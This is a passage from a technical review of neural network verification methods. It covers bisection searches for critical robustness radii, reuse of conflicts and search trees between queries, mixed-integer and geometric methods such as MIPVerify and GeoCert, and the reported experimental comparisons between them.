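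Even with a single verifier, certified radii are an unreliable way to compare networks, because the verifier can be more precise on some networks than on others. MaxLin certified larger radii than another verifier, 3DCertify, on ten of eleven networks, but slightly smaller radii on the eleventh.

A method that computes one estimate per query, without splitting, does about the same amount of work at every radius, with no peak near ε*. A search of n queries therefore takes roughly n times the work of one query.

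That changes if the verifier keeps improving its estimate until the proof succeeds. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* presents one such method, o-BuFFeT, for transformers that classify the sentiment of a sentence. It adjusts the slopes of its straight-line estimates step by step and can stop once the margin is positive. This took about 100 steps in one example, at a radius that a simpler method could also certify, and about 800 in another, at a radius that the simpler method could not. When o-BuFFeT cannot certify a radius, it runs for all the steps it is allowed, so failed queries take the most steps.

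The experiments covered ten models with 140 tasks each, and each task was a search for the largest certifiable change to one word's numerical representation. On the six-layer models, o-BuFFeT certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as the baseline's, an earlier method that computes a single estimate. On one of the two data sets, o-BuFFeT averaged 974 seconds per task on the six-layer model, against 11 for the baseline. A faster variant that chooses between two fixed slopes took 13 seconds and certified radii up to 1.8 times as large as the baseline's. The variant is clearly the better choice when a rough certified radius is enough.

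### Critical radii of many inputs

A critical radius describes one input, so judging a whole network requires many searches. Bosman, Berger and colleagues study the resulting "robustness distributions", which show how critical radii vary across a network's inputs. A distribution contains the results of fixed-bound tests at every radius. For example, the share of inputs with ε* above 2/255 is the share that a complete verifier would find robust at 2/255, and the same distribution gives the share at 1/255 or 8/255 without new queries.

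Testing 100 inputs at one radius takes 100 queries, while bisecting to one thousandth of the starting interval for each input takes 1,000, many of them close to ε*. Bosman and colleagues report that complete verification required so much computation on some CIFAR and traffic-sign networks that it limited the precision of the distributions. For inputs like these, the search yields only an interval, which may be too wide to show a small difference between two networks.

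Adversarial training, in which developers train a network on deliberately perturbed inputs, significantly increased the critical radii in most cases, both for training images and for new ones. Findings on how the radii are distributed are less consistent. Liu and colleagues found that the radii of correctly classified inputs followed a normal distribution on most of their networks, though for the larger ones they had only certified lower limits. Bosman and colleagues tested for a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the radius is normally distributed, and found that most adversarially trained networks did not fit it. Measuring a few radii and extrapolating the rest from an assumed curve would therefore be risky.

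Unfinished searches can also distort averages. In the QVIP experiments, the largest safe radius averaged 9 for the 6-bit network and 5 for the 4-bit one. These averages suggest the 6-bit network is more robust, but they leave out 32 and 41 images, respectively, whose searches did not finish and whose radii may be unusually large or small. A fairer summary would include the interval each unfinished search had reached.

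Sometimes the distribution of radii is needed only once, to choose a threshold. Liu and colleagues noticed that misclassified and adversarial inputs tend to have much smaller radii than correctly classified ones, and proposed rejecting any input whose radius is below a threshold. On their convolutional MNIST network, a threshold of 0.01 rejected 75% of ordinary misclassified inputs, at least 95% of the adversarial inputs from each attack they tried, and 3% of correctly classified inputs. They had to search for the radii of hundreds of inputs to choose this threshold, but checking a new input takes only one fixed-bound query at 0.01.

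## Reusing work from one query in the next

In a plain search, the verifier starts every query from scratch, although consecutive queries differ only in the bound. Elsaleh and colleagues modified Marabou to store the combinations of neuron phases it has ruled out and use them in later queries.

### Conflicts and refinement

When branch and bound proves a case safe, it has shown that no counterexample has that case's combination of phases. Either no input in the box produces those phases, or every input that does has an allowed output. Such a combination is a conflict. In the two-neuron network at ε = 0.4, the five-node proof ends in three safe cases, which give three conflicts:

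- h1 inactive
- h1 active and h2 inactive
- h1 active and h2 active

If a conflict consists of the phases ℓ1, …, ℓk, the matching logical clause is

¬ℓ1 ∨ ¬ℓ2 ∨ … ∨ ¬ℓk

where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". In words, any counterexample must differ from the conflict in at least one phase. The conflict "h1 active and h2 inactive" becomes the clause "h1 is inactive or h2 is active". The three clauses from ε = 0.4 contradict each other, which is another way of stating that the network is safe at that radius: no combination of phases remains for a counterexample.

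A conflict found at one radius is also valid at every smaller radius, because the smaller box lies inside the larger one. Any counterexample with those phases in the smaller box would have the same phases and the same forbidden output in the larger box, where the verifier has already ruled out such a counterexample.

This argument requires the network to stay the same, since a changed network could produce different phases for the same input. It otherwise works for any refinement of the earlier query, so conflicts also carry over from a lower output threshold to a higher one.

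Conflicts found at one radius do not carry over to a larger one. At ε = 0.4, "both active" is a conflict because y = 2·x1 is at most 0.8. At ε = 0.6, the input (0.6, 0) makes both neurons active and gives y = 1.2. If a verifier reused all three conflicts from 0.4, they would contradict each other, and it would wrongly report that 0.6 is safe without examining any input.

### How a SAT solver applies the conflicts

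A SAT solver is a program that decides whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses. Elsaleh and colleagues use one called CaDiCaL, with a variable for each neuron that is true if the neuron is active. A query then runs as follows:

1. The verifier clears the SAT solver and loads the conflicts from all earlier queries at larger radii.
2. For each case, it computes neuron ranges as usual. If they prove the case safe, it records the case's phases as a new conflict, unless the query has already recorded a conflict that contains only some of those phases.
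3. If the ranges do not settle the case, it passes the phases fixed so far to the SAT solver.
4. If these phases contradict the clauses, the verifier drops the case. Otherwise the SAT solver may deduce the phases of further neurons, and the verifier adds them to the case as constraints, which can narrow the ranges.
5. If the case is still open, the verifier splits it on another neuron.

For example, suppose a query at a larger radius yields the conflicts "neuron 3 active, neuron 7 inactive" and "neuron 3 active, neuron 7 active, neuron 9 inactive". In a later query at a smaller radius, the verifier splits on neuron 3. In the active case, the SAT solver deduces from the first conflict that neuron 7 must be active, and then from the second that neuron 9 must be active too, so the verifier doesn't need to split on either. If it also had the conflict "neuron 3 active, neuron 9 active", it could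 drop the active case.

The verifier calls the SAT solver only after computing the ranges, so reusing a conflict saves little work if the search reaches exactly the same case again. The ranges proved that case safe at the larger radius, and at a smaller radius they are usually narrower and would prove it again. Most of the savings come one level higher in the tree, where the verifier can skip one half of a split if it has already ruled that half out, or skip the whole split if it has ruled out both.

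### Which queries leave useful conflicts

Conflicts learned at one radius also hold at smaller radii, but may not hold at larger ones. After a "safe" answer, a search over radii queries only larger radii, so all the useful conflicts come from queries that ended in a counterexample or a timeout.

After a counterexample, every later query is at a smaller radius and can reuse any conflicts the verifier has recorded. If an attack finds the counterexample before the first split, there are no conflicts to reuse, because the verifier has not ruled out any cases. A query is most useful to later ones when the verifier proves many cases safe before it reaches one with a counterexample. This is more likely just above ε*, where counterexamples are rare. A verifier that is very good at finding counterexamples may therefore record fewer conflicts for later queries to use.

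A query that times out can leave many conflicts, since the verifier has spent its full time limit on it. In the previous section's example, the search timed out at 0.5, proved 0.25 safe and moved to 0.625. The query at 0.25 can use the conflicts from 0.5, but the query at 0.625 can't use any earlier conflicts. If the verifier then finds a counterexample at the full distance of 0.625, the next midpoint is 0.4375, and that query can use the conflicts from both 0.5 and 0.625.

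Reusing conflicts doesn't speed up bisection on the two-neuron network, where the search still takes 16 nodes. The search queries 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375. At 0.5, the verifier finds the counterexample at a corner of the box before it splits anything, so it records no conflicts. The other three queries are all safe and run in order of increasing radius, so none can reuse conflicts from another.

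A verifier that did not check corners would do no better. At any radius above 0.5, every combination of phases except "both inactive" contains a counterexample, so that is the only conflict a query there could leave for later ones. Queries at radii below 0.5 don't need it, because plain intervals already prove the whole "h1 inactive" case safe.

The order of the queries therefore determines how many conflicts the verifier can reuse. An upward sweep never reuses a conflict, because every earlier query was at a smaller radius. In a downward sweep, each query can use the conflicts from all the earlier ones. Bisection falls between the two, depending on how often it finds a counterexample or times out.

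### Three experiments

Elsaleh and colleagues compared Marabou with and without conflict reuse on three tasks. They counted a "propagation" each time inherited conflicts let the verifier drop a case or fix a neuron's phase.

| Task | Number of tasks | Average time without and with reuse | Solved without and with reuse | Conflicts per task | Propagations per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical radius, MNIST | 1,000 | 315.6 s, 233.5 s | 160, 185 | 107.4 | 8.2 |
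| Input splitting, Lyapunov certificates | 491 | 84.1 s, 43.9 s | 489, 491 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Explanations, traffic signs | 70 | not reported | not applicable | 92.1 | 2.3 |

The MNIST task is the search for critical radii described in the previous section, on a network with two layers of 256 neurons. Conflict reuse cut the average time by 26%. The gains were clearest on the harder images, including several on which only the version with reuse finished. But most searches did not finish, and Elsaleh and colleagues do not state whether the average times include them, so the 26% is hard to interpret.

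The main obstacle to finishing a search is the computation needed for proofs just below ε*. Conflict reuse does not remove this obstacle, because these proofs cannot use conflicts from earlier safe queries.

The input-splitting task comes from training a certificate for a spacecraft docking controller, a Lyapunov function represented by a neural network. Whenever the verifier finds a state that violates the certificate's conditions, the training procedure adds that state to the data and trains the certificate again. A full run produced 680 verification queries. Elsaleh and colleagues excluded the 189 that Marabou solved without splitting the input region, because conflict reuse could not affect them.

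For each of the other 491 queries, Marabou first ran for five seconds. When it timed out, it cut the widest input range in half and tried each half separately, with a time limit 1.5 times as long. It repeated this as needed, up to 1,200 seconds in total. Each half lies inside the region it came from, so Marabou can always reuse the conflicts from the unfinished attempt on that region.

Reuse made this task 1.92 times as fast, the largest speedup in the experiments. Including the 189 excluded queries would hardly change the speedup, since they took at most five seconds each. The task involves no search over bounds. Each of the 491 queries has a fixed bound and was too hard to answer in one attempt. Conflict reuse can therefore help engineers who check only one bound, and on this evidence it may help them more than it helps those who search for ε*.

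The explanation task looks for a small set of pixels that, when held at their original values, keep a classifier's answer the same whatever values the other pixels take. The procedure starts with all pixels fixed and tries to free them in groups. If the verifier answers "safe", the procedure can free the whole group. After a counterexample or a timeout, it tries a smaller group, which gives a smaller input region, so the verifier can reuse its conflicts. After a "safe" answer, the next query frees different pixels, and neither region contains the other.

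Only 70 of 1,000 traffic-sign images produced conflicts that the verifier could reuse, and the experiment covers only these. The average explanation had 844.2 pixels with reuse and 848.5 without, a difference of about 0.5%. Reuse mainly affected how quickly the explanations shrank. For roughly the first 20 seconds, the two versions were about equal, with the original sometimes slightly ahead because it did not have to record conflicts. After that, the version with reuse generally had the smaller explanation at any given time, which would matter to someone who stops the procedure early.

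### Why there are so few propagations

In the MNIST searches, the verifier recorded about 13 conflicts for every propagation. One reason is that it records every phase fixed in a case, whether or not the proof needed it. In the two-neuron network at ε = 0.4, it records "h1 active and h2 inactive". But if h2 is inactive, y equals h1, which is at most 0.8 whether or not h1 is active, so "h2 inactive" would be enough. The shorter conflict applies to twice as many combinations of phases. In a large network, a recorded conflict may contain dozens of phases, and the SAT solver can deduce something from it only in cases that match all but one of them.

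Finding the shortest version of each conflict would take more computation, and Elsaleh and colleagues leave this to future work. They also suggest using conflicts to choose which neuron to split next. A group at POSTECH, a South Korean university, is also working on how to shorten conflicts. *Utilization of Activation Property for Efficient Incremental Neural Network Verification*, the group's project page, last updated in October 2025, describes a database of rules extracted from cases that a verifier has ruled out, for use on similar networks. The raw rules are often too specific to be useful, so the group wants to reduce each one to the phases that made the case impossible. It was still looking for an efficient way to do this.

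A few propagations can still save a lot of time, because dropping one case near the root removes everything below it. In the MNIST task, reuse saved 82.1 seconds per search with 8.2 propagations, or about 10 seconds per propagation. Some of this saving may come from another change Elsaleh and colleagues made to Marabou, which lets it add and remove constraints between queries without encoding the network again. They do not report the effect of this change separately.

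### Origins in SAT and SMT solving

The idea of keeping conflicts comes from SAT solvers, which have long reused what they learn on one problem to solve the next. Niklas Eén and Niklas Sörensson showed in *Temporal Induction by Incremental SAT Solving* (2003) that a very small change to a typical SAT solver lets it solve a series of related problems efficiently. They used the modified solver to check safety properties of systems that run over many time steps.

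*An Extensible SAT-solver* (2004) describes the mechanism and presents MiniSat, a solver with fewer than 600 lines of code. MiniSat guesses values for variables and works out the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it finds the guesses that caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination. The clause follows from the original problem, so it stays valid as long as the problem's clauses remain.

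The user can then add clauses and run MiniSat again, or run it under temporary assumptions, which are values that the solver fixes for one run and then drops. The learned clauses do not depend on the assumptions, so the solver can keep these clauses for the next run.

The conflicts of a neural network verifier, by contrast, depend on the radius. A conflict found at radius 0.6 means that if the radius is at most 0.6, no counterexample has the phases in that conflict. Elsaleh and colleagues load conflicts only from radii larger than the current one, so this condition always holds.

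MiniSat's clauses are also more focused, because it traces each contradiction back to its causes and leaves out irrelevant guesses, whereas the modified Marabou records all the phases of a case. Eén and Sörensson explain that a single learned clause saves only a limited amount of work, but that the effect can become massive as clauses build on each other. The MNIST experiment, with about 100 conflicts and eight propagations per search, is far from reaching that effect. A large collection of clauses also slows down each deduction, so MiniSat periodically deletes clauses that have not been useful recently. The right number to keep varies from problem to problem.

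SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers extend SAT solvers to other kinds of constraints, such as linear inequalities, and can also reuse information learned from one problem when solving related ones. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) was an earlier attempt to apply this reuse to neural networks, and it cites Eén and Sörensson's work on temporal induction.

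Ugare and colleagues point out that SMT solvers can reuse their work when the user adds or deletes constraints, but not when existing constraints change slightly. Reducing a radius counts as adding a constraint, because the solver can go from 0.6 to 0.4 by keeping x1 ≤ 0.6 and adding x1 ≤ 0.4. To return to 0.6, the solver must delete x1 ≤ 0.4 and everything it learned from that constraint. Retraining a network changes the numbers inside existing constraints, so it requires a different kind of reuse.

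### Starting from an old search tree

IVAN, the tool that Ugare and colleagues built to re-check modified networks, keeps the search tree from the old network. It starts verifying the new network at the tree's leaves, which are the cases the verifier did not split further. Together the leaves cover every possible input, so the property holds for the new network if it holds in every leaf. If a leaf's estimate is no longer good enough, IVAN splits that leaf further.

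IVAN uses the old tree as a starting point, not as part of the new proof. It computes a new estimate for every leaf, so an unsuitable tree can slow verification but cannot cause a wrong answer. By contrast, a verifier that reuses a conflict relies on the conflict being true and does not check it again.

IVAN also learns which splits were worth making. It measures the improvement from a split as the smaller of the two gains in the margin estimate, one for each new case. It then adjusts the usual score for choosing the next neuron:

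new score = α · (usual score) + (1 − α) · (average improvement − θ)

Here α sets the weight of the usual score, and θ is the improvement that a split must exceed to gain priority. IVAN also removes from the old tree any splits that brought too little improvement. In one small example, the original tree has nine nodes, five of them leaves. Starting from the leaves takes five estimates instead of nine, and removing one poor split reduces this to three.

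IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verification from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and 3.8 times as fast on networks for aircraft collision avoidance (both geometric means). On the image classifiers, starting from the old leaves multiplied the speed of verification by 0.75 to 2.51, depending on the network and on whether the modified version stored its weights in 16 or 8 bits. Changing only the scores gave factors of 1.13 to 2.71, and the full method gave 1.25 to 4.43. Reusing information about which splits had worked therefore usually helped more than reusing the old tree.

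The benefit disappears if the network changes too much. When Ugare and colleagues randomly changed every weight by 2%, IVAN was still faster than starting from scratch on all five networks they tested. At 10%, it was slower on four of the five.

*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Olive, which also starts from the old leaves but first checks those most likely to contain a counterexample. It estimates that likelihood from each leaf's depth and margin estimate, as Oliva does for a single query, and comes in the same two versions.

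The experiments covered 1,445 problems on 15 modified MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Both versions of Olive had a higher average speedup than IVAN on 14 of the 15 networks. Almost all of this advantage came from problems with counterexamples, and Olive took about as long as IVAN on safe problems. IVAN solved 105 of the problems that plain branch and bound could not solve within 1,000 seconds, while the two versions of Olive solved 78 and 85.

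### What carries over when the bound changes

Neither set of experiments changed the bound, but the reasoning behind IVAN does not depend on what changes between two queries. The leaves of a tree cover every combination of phases at any radius, so a verifier could start from an old tree after raising or lowering the radius. It could do this even after a "safe" answer, when the conflicts are useless.

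On the two-neuron network, reusing leaves cuts the whole bisection search from 16 nodes to 12, whereas reusing conflicts saves none. The search takes one node at 0.5 and five at 0.25, where the tree has three leaves. At 0.375, the verifier can start from these leaves and prove all three safe, which takes three nodes instead of five. It can do the same at 0.4375.

Other products of a query differ in how far they carry over:

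| Product of an earlier query | If the radius shrinks | If the radius grows |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Still valid | May be false |
| Neuron range | Still valid, but may be wider than necessary | May be too narrow |
| Counterexample | Valid if it lies in the smaller box | Still valid |
| Search tree | Usable if the verifier checks every leaf again | Usable if the verifier checks every leaf again |
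| Scores for choosing splits | Usable, since they affect only speed | Usable, since they affect only speed |

The direction of the change still affects how much time an old tree saves. A larger radius usually needs more splits, so when the radius grows, the old tree is unlikely to contain many unnecessary ones. When the radius shrinks, the old tree may have far more splits than the new query needs. If it has 500 leaves and the new query needs only 50, starting from the old leaves takes 500 estimates, while building a new tree takes only 99, one for each node. IVAN's method of removing poor splits could reduce this extra work, but after a large reduction in the radius, it might still be faster to start again from the root.

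## Finding the bound in a single optimisation run

Bisection repeats much of its work because each query covers many of the same inputs as the one before. Strong and colleagues avoid this by optimising the bound directly, so that one run returns the critical bound.

### Two optimisation problems

In the first problem, the input region X is fixed and the largest output is unknown:

maximise w · f(x) subject to x ∈ X

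Here f is the network, and the weights w select the output of interest. The maximum is the critical threshold, which is 0.6 for the two-neuron network at ε = 0.3.

In the second problem, the set Y of undesired outputs is fixed and the radius is unknown:

minimise ‖x − x0‖ subject to f(x) ∈ Y

The minimum is ε*, and the input that attains it is the nearest counterexample, such as (0.5, 0) in the two-neuron network.

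For some verifiers, optimising may even take less computation than answering yes or no. Strong and colleagues discuss tools that compute the exact set of possible outputs as a collection of convex pieces. Such a tool solves one linear program per piece to find the largest output, whereas checking a property takes one per piece for each inequality in the property.

### Keeping the best value found

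Turning a branch-and-bound verifier into an optimiser takes only a small change to the loop. To maximise an output, the optimiser treats each case as follows:

1. It replaces the undecided neurons with linear inequalities and solves the resulting linear program. This gives an estimate that is never below the true maximum for the case.
2. If the estimate is lower than the best output found so far, it discards the case.
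3. Otherwise, it checks whether the real network produces the estimated output on the same input. If so, the estimate is the exact maximum for this case, and the optimiser keeps it if it is a new best.
4. If not, it splits the case on another neuron.

A verifier would stop at the first counterexample, whereas the optimiser records its value and continues. In an example from Strong and colleagues, the optimiser finds an output of 9 after two splits. It then discards a case whose estimate is 7 without splitting it, and finds that the last case contains no inputs, so the maximum is 9.

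To find the smallest perturbation that causes a failure, the optimiser computes a lower bound on the distance to any failure in each case. It discards a case if this bound is greater than the distance to the nearest failure found so far.

A good early value lets the optimiser discard more cases, and gradient-based attacks can find one quickly. Strong and colleagues tried three such attacks on their output problems, and each typically finished within a second. The values were often close to the true maximum, but some fell well short of it, and an attack alone can't show which ones.

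If the run stops early, it still gives an interval for the bound. When the run minimises the radius, the upper limit is the distance to the nearest counterexample found, and the lower limit is the smallest estimate among the open cases. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that narrows such an interval from both sides until the limits almost meet or it can stop early. The verifier finds counterexamples with a nonlinear program that represents each ReLU exactly, and it was substantially faster than verification by mixed-integer programming.

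### The mixed-integer form

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write the whole network this way and leave the branching to a general-purpose solver. Their tool is called MIPVerify. For a neuron with total t, output h and a range for t from l to u, they add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

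h ≥ 0, h ≥ t, h ≤ u · a, h ≤ t − l · (1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h = t, so the neuron is active. If a = 0, the first and third force h = 0, so the neuron is inactive. A stable neuron needs no such variable, because its phase is already known.

The radius then becomes one more variable, r:

minimise r subject to −r ≤ xi − x0i ≤ r for every input i, the network's inequalities, and f(x) ∈ Y

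A classifier can fail by choosing any of several wrong classes. Troxell and colleagues, who needed exact radii for their test queries, solved one such program for each wrong class and took the smallest result.

*Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same encoding with a fixed radius to find the smallest margin between the correct class and a chosen wrong one.

In tests by Tjeng and colleagues, MIPVerify computed smallest perturbations for small MNIST networks 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex, the predecessor of Marabou. When each pixel could change independently, the best lower limit certified by the incomplete verifiers they compared was less than half the true ε*.

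### What a free radius costs

The limits l and u must hold for every input in the solver's search space. When the radius is free, that space can be the entire input domain, such as every possible image, which makes the neuron ranges much wider.

Wide ranges weaken the solver's estimates. The solver gets an estimate by letting the variable a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the four inequalities into the straight-line estimate from the section on fixed bounds. Suppose x1 and x2 in the two-neuron network can each go up to 1. Both totals then range from −2 to 2, and the estimate allows h to be as large as (t + 2)/2. At the centre both totals are 0, so the estimate allows each neuron to output 1 and y to reach 2, although the real y is 0. The solver's first estimate of the smallest failing radius is therefore 0, which is useless.

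With this estimate, the optimiser needs all seven nodes of the full tree to find that ε* is exactly 0.5. Bisection with the same kind of estimate took 12 nodes and only narrowed ε* to between 0.4375 and 0.5. But a single fixed-bound query at 0.3 takes one node, because its narrower ranges are enough for a proof at the root.

Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of wide ranges on a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLU neurons. They checked the fixed radius 0.1 in every run. In one version they computed the neuron ranges within that radius, and in the other they computed them over all possible images and imposed the radius only afterwards. The wider ranges raised the average time per image from 3.52 to 57.96 seconds and the average number of nodes from 1.91 to about 650. With ranges computed within the radius, only about 121 neurons per image were unstable.

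These times exclude the 3,593 seconds that the second version spent once on computing ranges it could reuse for every image. That adds less than half a second per image over the 10,000 MNIST test images. The solver still used the fixed radius, so the experiment measures only the effect of wide ranges on solving time, not the time needed for a full search for ε*.

A known counterexample reduces the problem. If an attack finds a failure at distance 0.08, ε* is at most 0.08, so the optimiser can compute its ranges over a box of that half-width. This isn't always enough. In the two-neuron network, the first estimate is still 0 even with a box of half-width 0.5, the smallest that could contain a counterexample.

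Some researchers who use integer programming still search for the bound with repeated queries. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) solves a separate integer program at each fixed radius, doubling the radius until a proof fails and then bisecting.

### One run against bisection

Strong and colleagues compared three ways of finding the optimum, giving each two hours of processor time per problem. MarabouOpt is their modified version of Marabou, MarabouBin runs bisection with ordinary Marabou until the interval is narrower than 0.0001, and MIPVerify solves the mixed-integer form.

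The 785 problems came from three applications. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The taxiing networks estimate an aircraft's position from an image of 16 by 8 pixels. The MNIST networks have 10 or 20 layers and up to 800 neurons, and the problem was to find the smallest perturbation, up to 0.05, that produced a chosen wrong label. The table shows how many problems each tool solved and, in brackets, its average time on those.

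| Problem | Total | MIPVerify | MarabouBin | MarabouOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest perturbation, MNIST | 200 | 61 (1,625 s) | 29 (1,838 s) | 14 (944 s) |
| Smallest perturbation, collision avoidance | 225 | 138 (2,178 s) | 123 (4,103 s) | 174 (1,301 s) |
| Largest output, taxiing | 180 | 180 (18 s) | 120 (169 s) | 126 (49 s) |
| Largest output, collision avoidance | 180 | 90 (13 s) | 82 (1,310 s) | 97 (638 s) |

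MarabouOpt solved more problems than bisection in three of the four groups and was two to four times as fast on average in those groups. The average times are only roughly comparable, because each covers a different set of problems. MarabouOpt's low average on MNIST, for example, comes from just 14 problems, which were probably among the easier ones.

On MNIST, bisection solved twice as many problems as MarabouOpt. Strong and colleagues call such cases surprising and leave them for further investigation. Wide neuron ranges are a plausible cause. MarabouOpt has to start with a box of half-width 0.05, while the first bisection query covers a box of half-width 0.025. If that query finds a counterexample, bisection never examines the larger box. These networks are also deep, and overestimates of neuron ranges tend to grow from layer to layer.

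MIPVerify solved the most problems, 469, compared with 411 for MarabouOpt and 354 for bisection. It was the only tool to solve 86 of them, while MarabouOpt was the only one to solve 36. Together, the two optimisers solved all but three of the 522 problems that any tool solved, and bisection solved those three. It is therefore worth trying both optimisers on a new network.

The experiment does not compare a single run with the best possible search, because MarabouBin started each query from scratch instead of reusing the conflicts or search trees described in the previous section.

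### Moving the levels of a Lyapunov function

An optimiser can also adjust the property itself during the run. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers*, do this for Lyapunov functions, where the bounds are two levels, c1 and c2. The main condition they verify is:

if c1 ≤ V(x) ≤ c2, then V decreases as the system moves from x

A second condition prevents the system from leaving the region under study. Together, the two conditions guarantee that a system starting anywhere with V(x) ≤ c2 will reach the smaller set V(x) ≤ c1 in finite time and stay there. The lower level is necessary because V is a neural network whose value at the target state is not exactly zero, which makes small violations near the target unavoidable. Engineers want c1 as low as possible and c2 as high as possible, and earlier work usually found these levels by bisection.

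Li and colleagues start with a wide band between two levels, c1 and c2, and split the state space into boxes. The verifier tries to prove the condition for each box. If some boxes in a batch remain undecided, it searches the one with the worst estimate for a counterexample. When it finds one, it moves the closer level to exclude that state from the band. It then splits the undecided boxes and continues. The run succeeds when no undecided boxes remain and fails if the two levels meet.

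Suppose the band runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and the verifier finds a counterexample where V(x) = 0.85. With a safety margin of 0.001, it lowers the upper bound c2 to 0.849. If it has already proved that V decreases at every state in some box with V(x) between 0.1 and 0.9, that proof also covers the states in the box with V(x) between 0.1 and 0.849, so the verifier never has to repeat it.

This works because the levels only move inwards. If c2 rose again, a box might contain states that were above the old level, and the verifier would have to check them. The same restriction applies to conflicts.

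The final band may not be the widest possible. Every counterexample is a real violation, so no valid band can contain it, but moving either level could exclude a counterexample near the middle. Moving the closer level is sensible, though it may turn out to be the worse choice once the verifier finds more counterexamples. In practice, the set that c1 excludes was less than 0.1% of the certified region.

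The reported speedups are large, but they do not measure the benefit of moving the levels. On six two-dimensional systems, Li and colleagues' extended version of α,β-CROWN took 3 to 4 seconds per system, while dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas, took 114 to 39,265 seconds. The two programs differ in almost every respect, and Li and colleagues also gave α,β-CROWN tighter estimates for the derivatives in the condition. They do not compare their method with bisection using the same verifier.

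The difference would hardly matter on the small systems, where even 20 complete runs would take little more than a minute. It would matter much more for a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables, because verification took about 21 hours and a bisection might have needed several runs of that length.

### Searching outward from the centre

*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) describes GeoCert, which finds ε* without choosing a radius or computing ranges over a large box. Each combination of neuron phases corresponds to a region with flat faces, inside which the network is linear. Crossing a face normally switches one neuron. GeoCert starts in the region that contains the centre and lists that region's faces with their distances from the centre. It then repeatedly takes the nearest face from the list. If the face lies on the decision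 boundary, where the network's answer changes, its distance is ε*. Otherwise, GeoCert enters the region behind it and adds that region's faces to the list.

In the two-neuron network with its centre moved to (0.2, 0), both neurons are active at the start. The nearest faces, where one neuron or the other switches off, are 0.1 away. Beyond them, faces at distance 0.2 lead to the region where both neurons are inactive. The next face on the list is the line x1 = 0.5, at distance 0.3, where y reaches 1. The search ends there with ε* = 0.3.

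Each distance GeoCert reaches is also a certified lower limit, because it has already examined everything closer. In the example, the lower limit rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and then to 0.3. Jordan and colleagues speed up the search by using an adversarial example as an upper limit, so GeoCert can ignore faces that are farther away. They also use a limit on how fast the network's output can change, which lets GeoCert postpone directions in which the network is very confident and gives it a positive lower limit from the start.

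Jordan and colleagues compared GeoCert with mixed-integer programming on two small networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7. Both methods found the same exact radii, but mixed-integer programming was faster in all four tests. With independent pixel changes, it took 0.95 seconds on one network and 0.69 on the other, while GeoCert took 1.30 and 4.03 seconds.

On a larger network, neither method finished within five minutes. GeoCert had the higher certified limit on each of five randomly chosen images, for example 2.25 against 2.0 and 1.36 against 1.0. This comparison favours GeoCert because the mixed-integer solver tested only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and it may have been able to prove a radius between these, such as 2.2.

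Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification*, explore the same regions but with a fixed radius. Their method, FGP, enters a neighbouring region only if the face leading to it might lie within the radius, and reports "robust" when no such regions remain. This lets FGP avoid computing exact distances as GeoCert does, by solving an optimisation problem for each face. FGP instead extends the face into an infinite plane and computes the distance to that with a simple formula, which takes much less computation and can be evaluated for many faces at once on a graphics processor.

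The plane is never farther away than the face, so FGP may visit unnecessary regions but cannot miss a necessary one. At the decision boundary, however, the nearest point on the extended plane may lie outside the region, where the formula for the boundary no longer applies. If that point is not a real counterexample, FGP cannot rule out one nearby, and it returns "unknown" unless it finds a counterexample elsewhere.

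Fromherz and colleagues tested both tools on 100 inputs per network, with a limit of 120 seconds each. They measured perturbations by straight-line distance, with a radius of 0.25, or by the largest change to any pixel, with a radius of 0.01. For four MNIST networks, the table gives the number of inputs settled as robust or not robust, followed by the median time.

| Hidden layers | FGP, straight-line | GeoCert, straight-line | FGP, largest change | GeoCert, largest change |
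|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 neurons | 95, 0.012 s | 91, 10.99 s | 94, 0.004 s | 100, 0.360 s |
| 6 of 20 neurons | 88, 0.174 s | 58, 78.93 s | 95, 0.016 s | 100, 0.988 s |
| 9 of 20 neurons | 60, 7.389 s | 20, over 120 s | 88, 0.021 s | 97, 2.799 s |
| 3 of 40 neurons | 60, 6.712 s | 27, over 120 s | 93, 0.094 s | 98, 2.843 s |

With straight-line distance, FGP was much faster and settled more inputs on every network, mainly because GeoCert often ran out of time. With the largest-change measure, FGP was still 30 to 130 times as fast, but GeoCert settled more inputs, mostly because it found 20 counterexamples on these networks while FGP found six. Under this measure, a plane can have many nearest points. FGP picks one arbitrarily, and that point may not be a counterexample even if another is.

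The scores count only whether a tool gave a definite answer at the fixed radius, so they don't reflect GeoCert's ability to find the exact robust radius. FGP can also produce certified lower limits on that radius if it visits the nearest faces first, as GeoCert does. On three larger networks for Fashion-MNIST, a data set of clothing images, this version of FGP reached average limits of 0.124, 0.134 and 0.083 within a minute per image. FastLin, an incomplete verifier that took less than two seconds, reached 0.078, 0.092 and 0.021.

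## Bounds on the number of time steps

Each extra time step adds another copy of the network to the query, so an optimiser can't treat the horizon as a variable the way it can a radius. Engineers have to choose a horizon before writing the query, and they usually need several queries to find the critical horizon.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out that a controller that is robust at every step can still become unsafe as small errors compound, so checking one decision at a time is not enough. The survey describes single-step checks as the most mature kind and says that multi-step checks require much more computation.

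### Bounded model checking

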